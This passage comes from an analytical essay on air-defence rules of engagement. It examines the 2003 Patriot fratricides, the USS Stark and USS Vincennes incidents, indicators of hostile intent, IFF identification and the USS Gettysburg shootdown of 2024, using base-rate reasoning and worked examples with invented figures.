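This makes the second shootdown a different problem from the first. The Tornado was a real aircraft on a real path that matched loose criteria. If Hawley is right, the F/A-18's pilot died because of a path that no object was flying, and tighter limits on speed and height would have helped only if the false path fell outside them. Riggs (2004), a reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, suggests in his television investigation *Blue On Blue* that it fell within them. His sources described a highly credible missile symbol with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery.

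Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a mechanism for such tracks in his slides *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. Two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminate one aircraft. The first radar picks up its own echo and then, slightly later, an echo of the second radar's pulse, which it treats as a second object further away. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds would make this false object appear about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, because light travels 30 kilometres in that time and a radar halves the distance to account for the round trip. Postol calculated that, at certain aircraft heights and radar spacings, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

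Postol's title presents this as a conjecture. It fits Hawley's account of radar interference and the false missile tracks that Riggs saw on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion. But Postol used estimated battery positions, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so nobody could replay the engagement to test the idea. The conjecture explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown, which the RAF board explained sufficiently without false tracks.

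### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined Patriot's record in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

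The task force identified three shortfalls. First, the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, the major air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as planners had assumed, and a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but not these conditions. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force wanted more operator control and protective measures such as safe return corridors for aircraft.

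The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists subsequent changes, including satellite radio links for battalion command centres and software that better classified and matched airborne objects. The second shortfall has remained despite these changes. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, a commentary on the 2026 fighting with Iran, complains that each coalition partner still saw only its own air picture. The danger of shooting down friendly aircraft is not limited to Patriot. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports on the investigation into how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18.

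The task force also pointed out that there had been many chances for a mistake. If each of about 60 batteries had observed every sortie, they would have made nearly 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. The true number was lower, because no battery covered the whole theatre, but the task force still put the possible observations in the millions. An error that occurs once in a million observations can be expected to happen a couple of times in such a war.

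### What a positive test is worth

A test's accuracy does not by itself show how far to believe its result. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing being looked for is in the first place. Bayes' rule combines the two:

*odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio*

A test's likelihood ratio is the share of missiles it flags divided by the share of aircraft it flags. If a test flagged 99 per cent of missiles and 0.1 per cent of aircraft (invented figures), its likelihood ratio would be 99 ÷ 0.1 = 990. At the task force's ratio of missiles to aircraft, the odds that an object is a missile start at 1 to 4,000, and a positive result raises them to 990 to 4,000, or a probability of about 20 per cent.

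Among 10 missiles and 40,000 aircraft, the test flags about 10 missiles and 40 aircraft, so four out of five flagged objects are friendly. A crew who knew only that the test correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of aircraft would probably guess that most flagged objects were missiles.

Patriot and its crews did much better than this invented test. They shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, about one in 20,000. Yet Hawley counts only eleven engagements in total, so about 18 per cent were wrong. When real targets are this rare, a very low error rate per aircraft can still produce a high error rate per shot.

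A second indicator can help a great deal. Suppose it is true of 90 per cent of missiles and 0.9 per cent of aircraft, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. If it is independent of the first, it raises the odds from 990 to 4,000 to 99,000 to 4,000, or about 96 per cent. In the count, requiring the second indicator misses about one of the 10 missiles but removes nearly all the false alarms, leaving fewer than one aircraft on average.

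Riggs describes a crew using a check of this kind. Patriot operators could call up a track's flight data to see whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to his sources, the battery that shot down White's jet launched before anyone had checked. Officers at another battery, about 100 miles further back, then saw the symbol for the second F/A-18 change to a missile. They had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the data. The second aircraft survived.

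The figure of 96 per cent assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that whatever makes the first wrong about an aircraft does not make the second more likely to be wrong. If one false alarm in ten instead has a cause that fools both tests, about four aircraft pass both, along with nine missiles, and the probability drops to 67 per cent. If the second test merely repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 per cent. On 2 April, the operators at two batteries and a command centre treated their agreement as strong confirmation. If interference between the radars had produced the track, much of that agreement came from one fault.

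The ratio of 4,000 to 1 is an average over a whole month and a whole theatre, and a crew can often estimate the prior odds for a particular track more accurately. A launch warning from another sensor raises the odds of a missile for the next few minutes, whereas a track on a published return route to a friendly base is more likely than average to be an aircraft. The nine missiles in the ratio were also all ballistic, so it does not give the odds that the crew that shot down the Tornado was facing an anti-radiation missile, as it believed. To estimate those odds, the crew would have needed to know how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq had and how often it fired them, which the RAF board wanted included in the criteria.

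### How sure is sure enough

The decision to fire depends on how bad each error would be as well as on how likely the target is to be a threat. A crew might reasonably shoot at something that is probably harmless if holding fire means a 20 per cent chance of a chemical warhead landing on a camp.

Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *L*<sub>wrong</sub> the loss from a wrong engagement and *L*<sub>missed</sub> the loss from a missed one. Assume for the moment that every shot hits and every attacker left alone gets through. Firing causes a loss only if the object is not hostile, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>wrong</sub>. Holding fire causes a loss only if the object is hostile, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*<sub>missed</sub>. Firing is the better choice when

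(1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>wrong</sub> < *p* × *L*<sub>missed</sub>

which rearranges to

*p* > *L*<sub>wrong</sub> ÷ (*L*<sub>wrong</sub> + *L*<sub>missed</sub>)

Only the ratio of the losses matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a wrong engagement is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 75 per cent. Conversely, someone who fires at 20 per cent is acting as though a missed missile were at least four times as bad as a wrong engagement. Any rule about when to fire implies a number for the value of a pilot's life, even though commanders may dislike setting one.

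The threshold and the odds both change with the situation. The next table applies the two tests above to three situations, again with invented figures.

| | Peace | Crisis | Mass attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles to harmless objects | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 4,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Loss, wrong to missed | 19 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Threshold for firing | 95% | 75% | 20% |
| Probability after the first test | 0.1% | 20% | 99% |
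| Probability after both tests | 9% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Best action | hold, even if both are positive | fire only if both are positive | fire if the first is positive |

In peacetime, almost nothing in the sky is hostile, and a wrong engagement may kill everyone aboard an airliner and start a war. Even two positive tests leave the probability that a track is hostile far below the threshold for firing, so automatic fire makes little sense without much stronger evidence. In a mass attack, the commander has ideally cleared friendly aircraft from the area. Harmless tracks are then more likely to be debris or decoys, so the average loss from hitting one is lower, while each missile that gets through may sink a ship.

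That last argument fails if friendly aircraft are still flying through the same airspace, as they were in 2003. Patriot's operating protocol suited the conditions in the right-hand column of the table, but the batteries were working in conditions closer to those in the middle column. A commander who expects a mass attack and lowers the threshold in advance puts friendly aircraft at risk even if the attack never comes.

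The losses also differ between kinds of missile in the same war. The task force noted that concern about chemical warheads shaped how crews defended against ballistic missiles. A single such warhead could kill many people on a crowded base. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the battery's radar and the people near it, though losing the radar also exposes the troops it protects. So there was a case for setting separate thresholds, with more certainty required before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile than at a supposed ballistic one.

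The formula omits two things that a drafter has to account for. First, firing uses up an interceptor and may miss, so the threshold should rise when interceptors are scarce. Second, the formula compares firing now with never firing, but a crew with a minute to decide can often use thirty seconds of it to collect evidence, although a crew facing a missile nine seconds away cannot. The RAF board judged that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado.

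After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval, so Hawley concluded that the order had effectively removed Patriot from combat. The order prevented further wrong engagements by accepting that Patriot might fail to engage almost any number of real threats. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the decision harmed nobody.

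### The price of narrow criteria

Criteria and thresholds are linked. Tightening the criteria usually raises the likelihood ratio, so a match is stronger evidence of an attack, but more real attackers also fail to match. A drafter can compare the two effects by counting errors.

Suppose broad criteria match 99 per cent of missiles and 0.1 per cent of aircraft, as in the first test, and narrow criteria match 90 per cent of missiles and 0.005 per cent of aircraft. With 10 missiles and 40,000 aircraft, the broad criteria lead to about 40 wrong engagements and almost no missed missiles, while the narrow criteria lead to 2 wrong engagements and 1 missed missile. The narrow criteria are better in this case unless a missed missile is more than about 42 times as bad as a wrong engagement. With 100 missiles and 1,000 aircraft, the broad criteria lead to about one error of each kind, while the narrow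 criteria lead to 10 missed missiles and almost no wrong engagements. The broad criteria are then better unless a wrong engagement is more than about 9.5 times as bad as a missed missile.

This calculation supports the RAF board's preference for tighter criteria in 2003, but it assumes that the drafters know which missiles the enemy has. If half of the 10 missiles in the first case were of a type that intelligence had overlooked, the narrow criteria would let through five or six instead of one. The broad criteria would then be justified if a missed missile were only about seven times as bad as a wrong engagement. In Bayesian terms, leaving a weapon off the list sets its prior odds to zero, so no evidence can raise them.

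Iraq also fired five Seersucker cruise missiles at Kuwait, a threat the defence had not concentrated on. CSBA's *The Cruise Missile Challenge*, a think-tank study, notes that the Patriot batteries that stopped all nine ballistic missiles failed to detect or intercept any of the cruise missiles. One came close to hitting the US Marine Corps headquarters in Kuwait. Gormley (2012), in *Cruise Missiles and NATO Missile Defense*, blames the failure on years of political and bureaucratic preference for ballistic missile defence. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

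The Seersuckers only partly support the case for broad criteria. A rule can only match tracks that the computer has. Gormley says that ground-based systems cannot deal effectively with low-flying missiles without better sensors overhead, and rewriting Patriot's target criteria would not have supplied those sensors.

Radar filters also act as target criteria, and they apply before a track reaches any firing rule. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon, a slow object that few people had been expecting, spent several days over the United States and Canada. FlightGlobal reported that General Glen VanHerck, who led the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), said radars discard objects outside chosen limits of speed, size and height so that birds and clouds do not trigger alerts. In PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects*, the retired Canadian general Scott Clancy said that operators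 filter out whatever does not fit the threats they expect.

NORAD then widened its radar filters. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (2023), NORAD soon tracked three unidentified objects, over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron. The United States shot down all three. The wider filters had let in objects that the old ones excluded, and nobody had identified them before firing. There was no reason to assume that these newly visible slow objects were as likely to be hostile as the kinds of object the old filters let through.

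An attacker can also choose a flight path outside the criteria. Gormley reports that states often say they buy cruise missiles because low flight is hard to defend against. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026), a lobby group for missile defence, claims that an Iranian F-5, a 1960s fighter design, bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait. It says the aircraft flew low, beneath the coverage of a Patriot radar set up for ballistic missiles and higher aircraft. If so, the pilot needed no secret knowledge of the battery's rules, because anyone can work out roughly which areas a ground radar cannot cover.

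Some criteria can be narrowed with very little loss of protection. In 2003 Patriot crews did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, a Central Command spokeswoman told Arms Control Today (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). Requiring the predicted impact point to be in the defended area excludes missiles that would do no harm, whatever their type, and an attacker who wants to hit that area cannot easily avoid meeting the requirement. It is therefore better to be strict about the impact point than about a speed limit copied from a list of known weapons. An impact-point requirement does not protect against a false track with a false impact point, such as the one seen by the operators who shot down the F/A-18.

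Drafters can also use two sets of criteria, a broad one for what the crew see and investigate and a narrow one for what the weapon may fire at by itself. The crew then still see an unfamiliar missile, and the weapon does not automatically fire at a friendly jet that looks slightly like a missile. This depends on the crew having enough time and information to deal with tracks that meet only the broad criteria. A battery using this approach in 2003 could have shown the Tornado as a possible anti-radiation missile and left the decision to its operators. They would still have had only one minute to decide, with up to 50 tracks to monitor and a radio relay through the adjacent battery.

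## Judging hostile intent at sea

The Patriot crews of 2003 were mistaken about what was on their screens. A warship's crew may know that an aircraft or boat is real and still have to judge what the people in it are about to do. The US Navy misjudged this in opposite ways within fourteen months. In May 1987, the crew of the USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi fighter, whose missiles then killed 37 of the crew. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that posed no threat.

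### Why a ship may fire before it is hit

One anti-ship missile can cripple a warship, so a crew that waits for a hostile act may be unable to fight back. The US standing ROE therefore give commanders both the right and the obligation to act in self-defence against demonstrated hostile intent. When time and circumstances permit, commanders should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

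Military lawyers have written guides to help other countries draft their own rules. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) draws on British, Canadian, Australian and American experience but does not necessarily represent those governments' views. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* covers national and multinational rules for real operations, exercises and war games. American officers also have the U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). Neither the Sanremo nor the Newport handbook authorises anyone to fire. A multinational force that wants a single engagement rule must still decide whose understanding of hostile intent to encode.

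The US standing rules contain no checklist of evidence for hostile intent. The rules in force in the Persian Gulf in 1988 were more specific about identity. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes, records that ships had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and engaging it, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. But a nervous crew is especially likely to see hostile intent in an unidentified aircraft flying towards their ship, so this exception weakened the identity requirement in the cases where a mistake was most likely.

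### What the usual indicators are worth

Crews infer intent from a handful of indicators. Innocent craft can produce all of them, and an attacker can avoid most of them cheaply.

| Indicator | How an innocent craft can produce it | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing course | Easily: the ship is under an air route or near a harbour | Easily at first: aim to one side and turn in late |
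| High speed | Easily: airliners and fighters share much of their speed range | Easily: fly at an airliner's speed |
| Loss of height | Easily: the aircraft is coming in to land | Easily: stay level until the weapon is away |
| Weapon-radar emissions | Seldom: a military crew may be tracking the ship without meaning to attack | Easily, with a weapon that needs no radar |
| Origin | Easily: civilians share the airfield or port | With some planning: start elsewhere or join civilian traffic |
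| No response to warnings | Easily: the crew are busy or on another frequency | Very easily: answer, and claim a peaceful purpose |

Emissions from a weapon radar are the strongest of these signs, because an airliner has no such radar. The absence of emissions is much weaker evidence that an aircraft is harmless. Iran's F-14 fighters could approach with their radars off, and Iran had more than 1,000 Maverick missiles, which a pilot could guide by television from up to 13 nautical miles away.

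Speed is a poor way to tell an F-14 from an Airbus airliner. Fogarty lists Iranian F-14s at 350 to 400 knots on patrol and 500 to 550 knots when intercepting other aircraft. The type of Airbus that the Vincennes shot down normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and cruises at 450 to 460. A track at 380 or 450 knots could easily be either aircraft.

A closing course is hard to interpret at long range because an aircraft that will pass near a ship points almost straight at it. An aircraft that will pass 4 nautical miles from a stationary ship points only 8 degrees away from it at 28 miles. At 10 miles the angle has grown to 24 degrees, but by then the crew have little time to notice.

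Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful indicators, mainly as evidence of peaceful intent. A ship was unlikely to treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat. An airliner that has just taken off from a nearby coast is still too low for its altitude to count as such evidence.

### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

The frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. According to the released version of the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp (U.S. Navy, 2018), an American radar aircraft reported an Iraqi Mirage heading down the Gulf, and the Stark's crew tracked it continuously once their own radar had found it. Each course change brought the Mirage closer, and at 30 miles it turned towards the ship. Less than five minutes later, two Exocet missiles hit the Stark about 30 seconds apart. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*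 (Crane, 2019) puts the toll at 37 dead and 21 wounded.

When the Mirage first began to close, the tactical action officer expected it to pass no nearer than 11 nautical miles, and the watch prepared to collect data for a routine report on it. But they knew that a Mirage could carry the Exocet, which had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles. The expected distance was therefore no reassurance, since the aircraft was within firing range before it turned.

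The Stark's crew gave little weight to the possibility of an attack by Iraq, which had no quarrel with the United States, and they may have judged Iraqi policy correctly. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported the Pentagon's account that the pilot felt sure his target was inside a zone where Iraq treated every ship as hostile. American tracking data put the Stark 10 to 15 nautical miles outside that zone. If the pilot was sincere, he meant to hit the ship but not to attack the United States. Even if a crew knows which governments are friendly, a friendly government's pilot may still mistake their ship for something else and attack it.

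Poor readiness also left the ship exposed. When the attack began, nobody was at the weapons control officer's position, and the technician assigned to a fire-control radar and the Phalanx gun had left on personal business. Phalanx was in standby, so an encoded rule would not have helped. The Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. Sharp concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it without the crew taking the first hit, had they used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

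### The rules after the Stark

The Navy then gave its commanders in the Gulf revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the revision clarified commanders' authority to act when another craft showed hostile intent. He said it also emphasised that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their units.

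The American rules of engagement do seem to have been "clarified" after the Stark attack. The standing operation order for American ships in the Gulf included guidance from September 1986, eight months before the attack, that a suicide attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. Another passage in the same part of the order said that the force did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The permission to fire first was not simply a product of the Stark attack, but commanders felt more strongly expected to use it afterward. Fogarty listed the Stark incident among the grounds for the Vincennes captain's decision.

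In September 1987 the United States also issued a notice asking aircraft in the region to listen on the distress frequencies and warning that those that ignored calls and flew in a threatening manner might be at risk. Ships meanwhile had instructions to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving an Iranian airport therefore received this label just for taking off, and a ship then needed a reason to remove it. After the shootdown, General George Crist, who led US Central Command, ordered a correction to this guidance and put quotation marks around the word "all".

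### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used the airport. In the days before, the crew had received warnings of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend and news that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas.

The evidence against the gunboats was much stronger than that against the aircraft. The crew of the ship's helicopter had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away and could identify which group of boats had fired. Before approving the use of guns, the regional commander also asked whether the boats were leaving. Two had turned towards the American ships, though the ships were approaching the boats at high speed.

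Two missiles destroyed the airliner seven minutes after the ship's radar picked it up at 47 nautical miles. When Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, he had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time on the gun battle. One of his guns had jammed, and the hard turn at 30 knots to bring another to bear threw books and loose equipment around the combat centre.

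Specialists later compared the crew's recollections with the ship's data tapes.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Change in altitude | Descending over the last 15 nautical miles | Climbing from take-off until the missiles hit |
| Altitude near the end | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet on impact |
| Speed near the end | 445 knots | 385 knots |
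| Transponder code | Mode II 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s | Mode III 6760 only |

The mistake about the code has a fairly clear technical explanation. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and used a separate display to challenge its transponder. That display picked up replies from a fixed area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. For almost 90 seconds the area stayed over the airport while the airliner flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals much further than normal, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply. The operator attributed it to the airliner and announced an F-14.

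Fogarty could not fully explain the altitude reports. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. He may have read out falling ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. The 7,800 feet that several people remembered matches the aircraft's height about half a minute after the missiles hit it. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort data to fit it. The large screens the captain used could not show altitude, and the officer advising him on the air threat did not check his own display.

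The crew's version also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor, when it had been climbing inside the corridor.

### One indicator rule, two sets of data

Suppose the ship had used a rule that checked seven indicators when an aircraft came within 10 nautical miles and recommended firing if at least five were true. All the rule's limits are invented.

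| Indicator | Crew's version | Recorded version |
|---|---|---|
| Course passes within 5 nautical miles | true | true |
| Speed above 400 knots | true | false |
| Losing height | true | false |
| Military transponder code | true | false |
| Weapon radar detected | false | false |
| Took off from an airfield used by the military | true | true |
| No answer to warnings | true | true |
| Total | 6 | 3 |
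| Output | recommend firing | hold |

Encoding the rule would have removed the errors about altitude and speed. The computer had both values from the radar, so nobody would have needed to read them off a screen and shout them across a noisy room. Correcting those two lines alone reduces the crew's total from six to four, and at four the rule does not permit firing.

The transponder error is harder to remove. The ship's main computer had attached only the civilian code to the track, so a rule that used that record would have classified the aircraft correctly. But the crew had also entered the aircraft into the system as an F-14, and a rule that accepted an operator's label as proof of a military aircraft would have repeated their mistake. Software can make the same kind of mistake by attaching one aircraft's reply to another aircraft's track. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way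 to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft, which would address the cause of the error.

Three indicators are true in both versions, and all three had innocent explanations. The airliner came from Bandar Abbas because its passengers boarded there. It was heading roughly towards the Vincennes because the ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of the airliner's route. It did not answer the warnings, probably because the pilot was not listening to them. If the threshold had been three indicators instead of five, the rule would have recommended firing at the airliner even with perfect data.

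A higher threshold could let a hostile aircraft through. An F-14 would also score three if it left the same airfield at 380 knots with its radar off and no military code, then flew level and ignored the radio. No threshold can separate that fighter from the airliner, because all seven indicators are the same for both.

Crowe defended the captain with much the same argument. He thought neither error had decided the outcome. An attacker might send a civilian code or none, as Iranian F-4s had done in April, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still descend and attack. Without the F-14 report, he wrote, the track would have remained an assumed enemy and the crew would probably have done the same. But Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

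Crowe is right that the accurate data did not prove the aircraft harmless. But his argument justifies firing only if the crew could demand such proof, and an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas had almost no way to supply it. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His reasons included its course relative to his ship, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The comparison is imperfect because he was under less pressure and the aircraft was not coming towards him, but it shows that an experienced officer could reach the opposite conclusion at the time.

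The six points in the crew's column were not independent either. Once someone had announced an F-14, people expected it to speed up and dive, and then reported that it had. An indicator rule that accepts verbal reports should count all reports that began with one announcement as a single point.

Fogarty recommended leaving the ROE unchanged and altering the air traffic instead. Airliners would climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf. A civilian flight would then look different from a low-flying attacker by the time a ship had to judge it, and a rule could rely more on altitude. An attacker could still climb to the same height, but it would have to descend to use many of its weapons, and radar could detect the descent.

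### Making an object reveal its intent

A warning can produce evidence that watching alone does not. The crew tell an approaching craft to turn away, then see whether it does. If it ignores a radio call, they try something harder to miss. The operation order for the Gulf listed further steps: locking on with a fire-control radar, manoeuvring to give the weapons a clear line of fire, firing flares, flashing searchlights, training guns on the craft and firing warning shots.

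An aircraft flying at 385 knots covers the distance from 20 nautical miles to 10 in about a minute and a half, while a boat doing 40 knots takes 15 minutes. A crew can work through most of the list of steps with the boat, but may have time for only a few radio calls to the aircraft.

The order also required crews to be "confident that the warning has been received" before they treated continued approach as grounds for self-defence. Someone turning the order into code could easily lose this condition. Fogarty observed that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a challenge unless it replies or turns away. A pilot who carries straight on may be ignoring the warning or may not have heard it.

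American ships sent nine warnings during flight 655's approach. Five used a military distress frequency, although the Navy's briefing for arriving ships had said commercial aircraft would not answer on it. The other four used the international distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring because he was busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers. The wording would not have helped him much, because it gave a course, speed and position or bearing but did not identify the flight unmistakably. Locking on with radar could not replace a radio warning, because airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect it.

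How strongly silence after a warning suggests hostile intent depends on how many innocent craft would also be silent. Suppose that 95 per cent of attackers do not answer a warning, and that 80 per cent of airliners do not either, mostly because they never hear it (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so silence barely changes the odds that a craft is hostile. If better frequencies and clearer wording reduced the share of silent airliners to 5 per cent, the ratio would be 19. An encoded rule could treat "ignored a warning" as unknown until the crew have some reason to think the warning got through.

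The Vincennes crew had few chances to learn how airliners responded to challenges. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. The military aircraft did not all respond the same way. In April an Iranian F-4 kept closing on the USS Wainwright despite repeated warnings, and the ship fired on it and damaged it. On the morning of the shootdown, an Iranian military patrol aircraft, a P-3, answered the Vincennes at once, said it was on a search mission and promised to stay clear.

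A change of course is better evidence of intent than a radio reply, because an attacker who turns away loses time and position but can reply without losing either. A computer can also measure a change of course. But obeying a warning can be dangerous. In June 1988 a British Airways flight near Dubai turned as the USS Halyburton had instructed and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft. A pilot who refuses a warship's order may be following instructions from air traffic control.

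Uncrewed craft weaken the method further, because nobody is aboard to hear a radio call or be frightened by a flare. A distant operator might notice the flare if the camera was pointing at it, but a drone following a preset route would carry on whether it was surveying a pipeline or carrying explosives. In that case the ship can change course and see whether the drone follows, although a drone that follows may only be filming the ship. This test needs time too, because a ship at 30 knots moves only half a nautical mile in a minute, and a small drone a few miles away would barely have to turn to stay on target.

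## Recognising friendly and civilian craft

A fighter that flies like an airliner will pass any test based on behaviour. Identification can be more reliable, because a friendly craft can carry a secret key that an attacker lacks, and equipment that proves this without revealing the key. Such proof can show that a craft is friendly, but its absence does not show that a craft is hostile.

### Challenge and coded reply

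The device that sends an IFF challenge is called an interrogator. In the oldest modes, 1, 2 and 3, the transponder replies with a number that the crew or ground staff have set, and anyone who has overheard the number can send it. In 1988, the Vincennes crew based their mistaken report of an F-14 on a number of this kind.

Mode 4, for decades the secure mode of the United States and its NATO allies, added encryption. The interrogator and the transponder share a secret key that military forces change regularly. The interrogator sends an encrypted challenge, and the transponder uses the key to check that the challenge is genuine and work out the correct reply. The interrogator does the same calculation and accepts only that reply. An enemy without the key has to guess. If there were 16 possible replies (an invented number), a guess would succeed once in 16 challenges, and three correct guesses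 in a row would happen once in 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 attempts.

Mode 4 did not tie its messages to the time of day, so an enemy could record a genuine challenge and retransmit it while the same key was in force. Friendly transponders would answer and reveal their positions. The cipher also dated from a time when computers were much weaker.

Mode 5 uses newer cryptography and includes the time in the calculation, so a recorded message soon stops working. It also spreads its signal across a wider band, which makes it harder to jam or overhear. Each aircraft has its own number, so the interrogator can separate two aircraft flying close together. The United States and NATO set mid-2020 as the date for replacing Mode 4, though some forces finished later. Neither mode protects against an enemy who captures a working transponder with the current keys still loaded.

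### What a missing reply is worth

An aircraft that does not reply to an identification query is not necessarily an enemy. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have lost power, as the Tornado's probably had in 2003, or its crew may have loaded an expired key. The signal may be blocked by the aircraft's wing during a turn or by jamming. The fault may also be in the defender's interrogator. Civilian aircraft carry no military transponder, and an ally's aircraft may lack the right equipment.

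How strongly a missing reply suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends mainly on how well the identification system is working. Suppose a ship is tracking 40 friendly aircraft and 2 attackers, and the attackers never send a valid reply (all figures are invented).

| State of the IFF system | Friends that reply | Silent friends | Silent attackers | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
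| Working: 95% of friends get a reply through | 38 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Degraded: 50% get through | 20 | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| Dead: none get through | 0 | 40 | 2 | 5% |

In the bottom row, a craft's silence gives the ship no information, because the 5 per cent figure is the same as the starting share of attackers. Adding ten airliners reduces the top-row figure from 50 to 14 per cent, even though the equipment is working properly.

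A valid reply is far stronger evidence than silence. If 95 per cent of friends can produce a valid reply and an attacker can do so once in 4,096 tries, the likelihood ratio is about 3,900 to 1 in favour of a friend. The ratio for silence is 20 to 1 in favour of an attacker when the system works, 2 to 1 when it is degraded and 1 to 1 when it is dead. A silent track can look the same on the crew's display in all three cases, so a crew who do not know the system's condition cannot tell how much weight to give the silence.

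### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024 local time (late on 21 December UTC), the Gettysburg shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets and narrowly missed another. The Navy released a redacted investigation report in December 2025.

The ship's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report's list of intermittent IFF faults: old data stayed on the display, Mode 5 data did not appear, and IFF did not match up with the network through which ships share radar measurements. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), a summary of the press coverage, gives an average of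 11 identification breakdowns a day. Link 16, the data link over which friendly aircraft report their positions, had also been dropping out. According to Air Force Times, it failed for about three hours on the evening of the shootdown.

The Gettysburg's crew also knew too little about the carrier's plans. The ship had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Not every unit received the briefing on how the carrier's aircraft would defend the group. When the Houthis responded with drones and missiles sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough by the change to call his superiors.

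Several other sources of information were weak as the jets came back. The Gettysburg was landing a helicopter and had to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired. The radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the cruiser's combat centre changed during the jets' return, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. People on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile.

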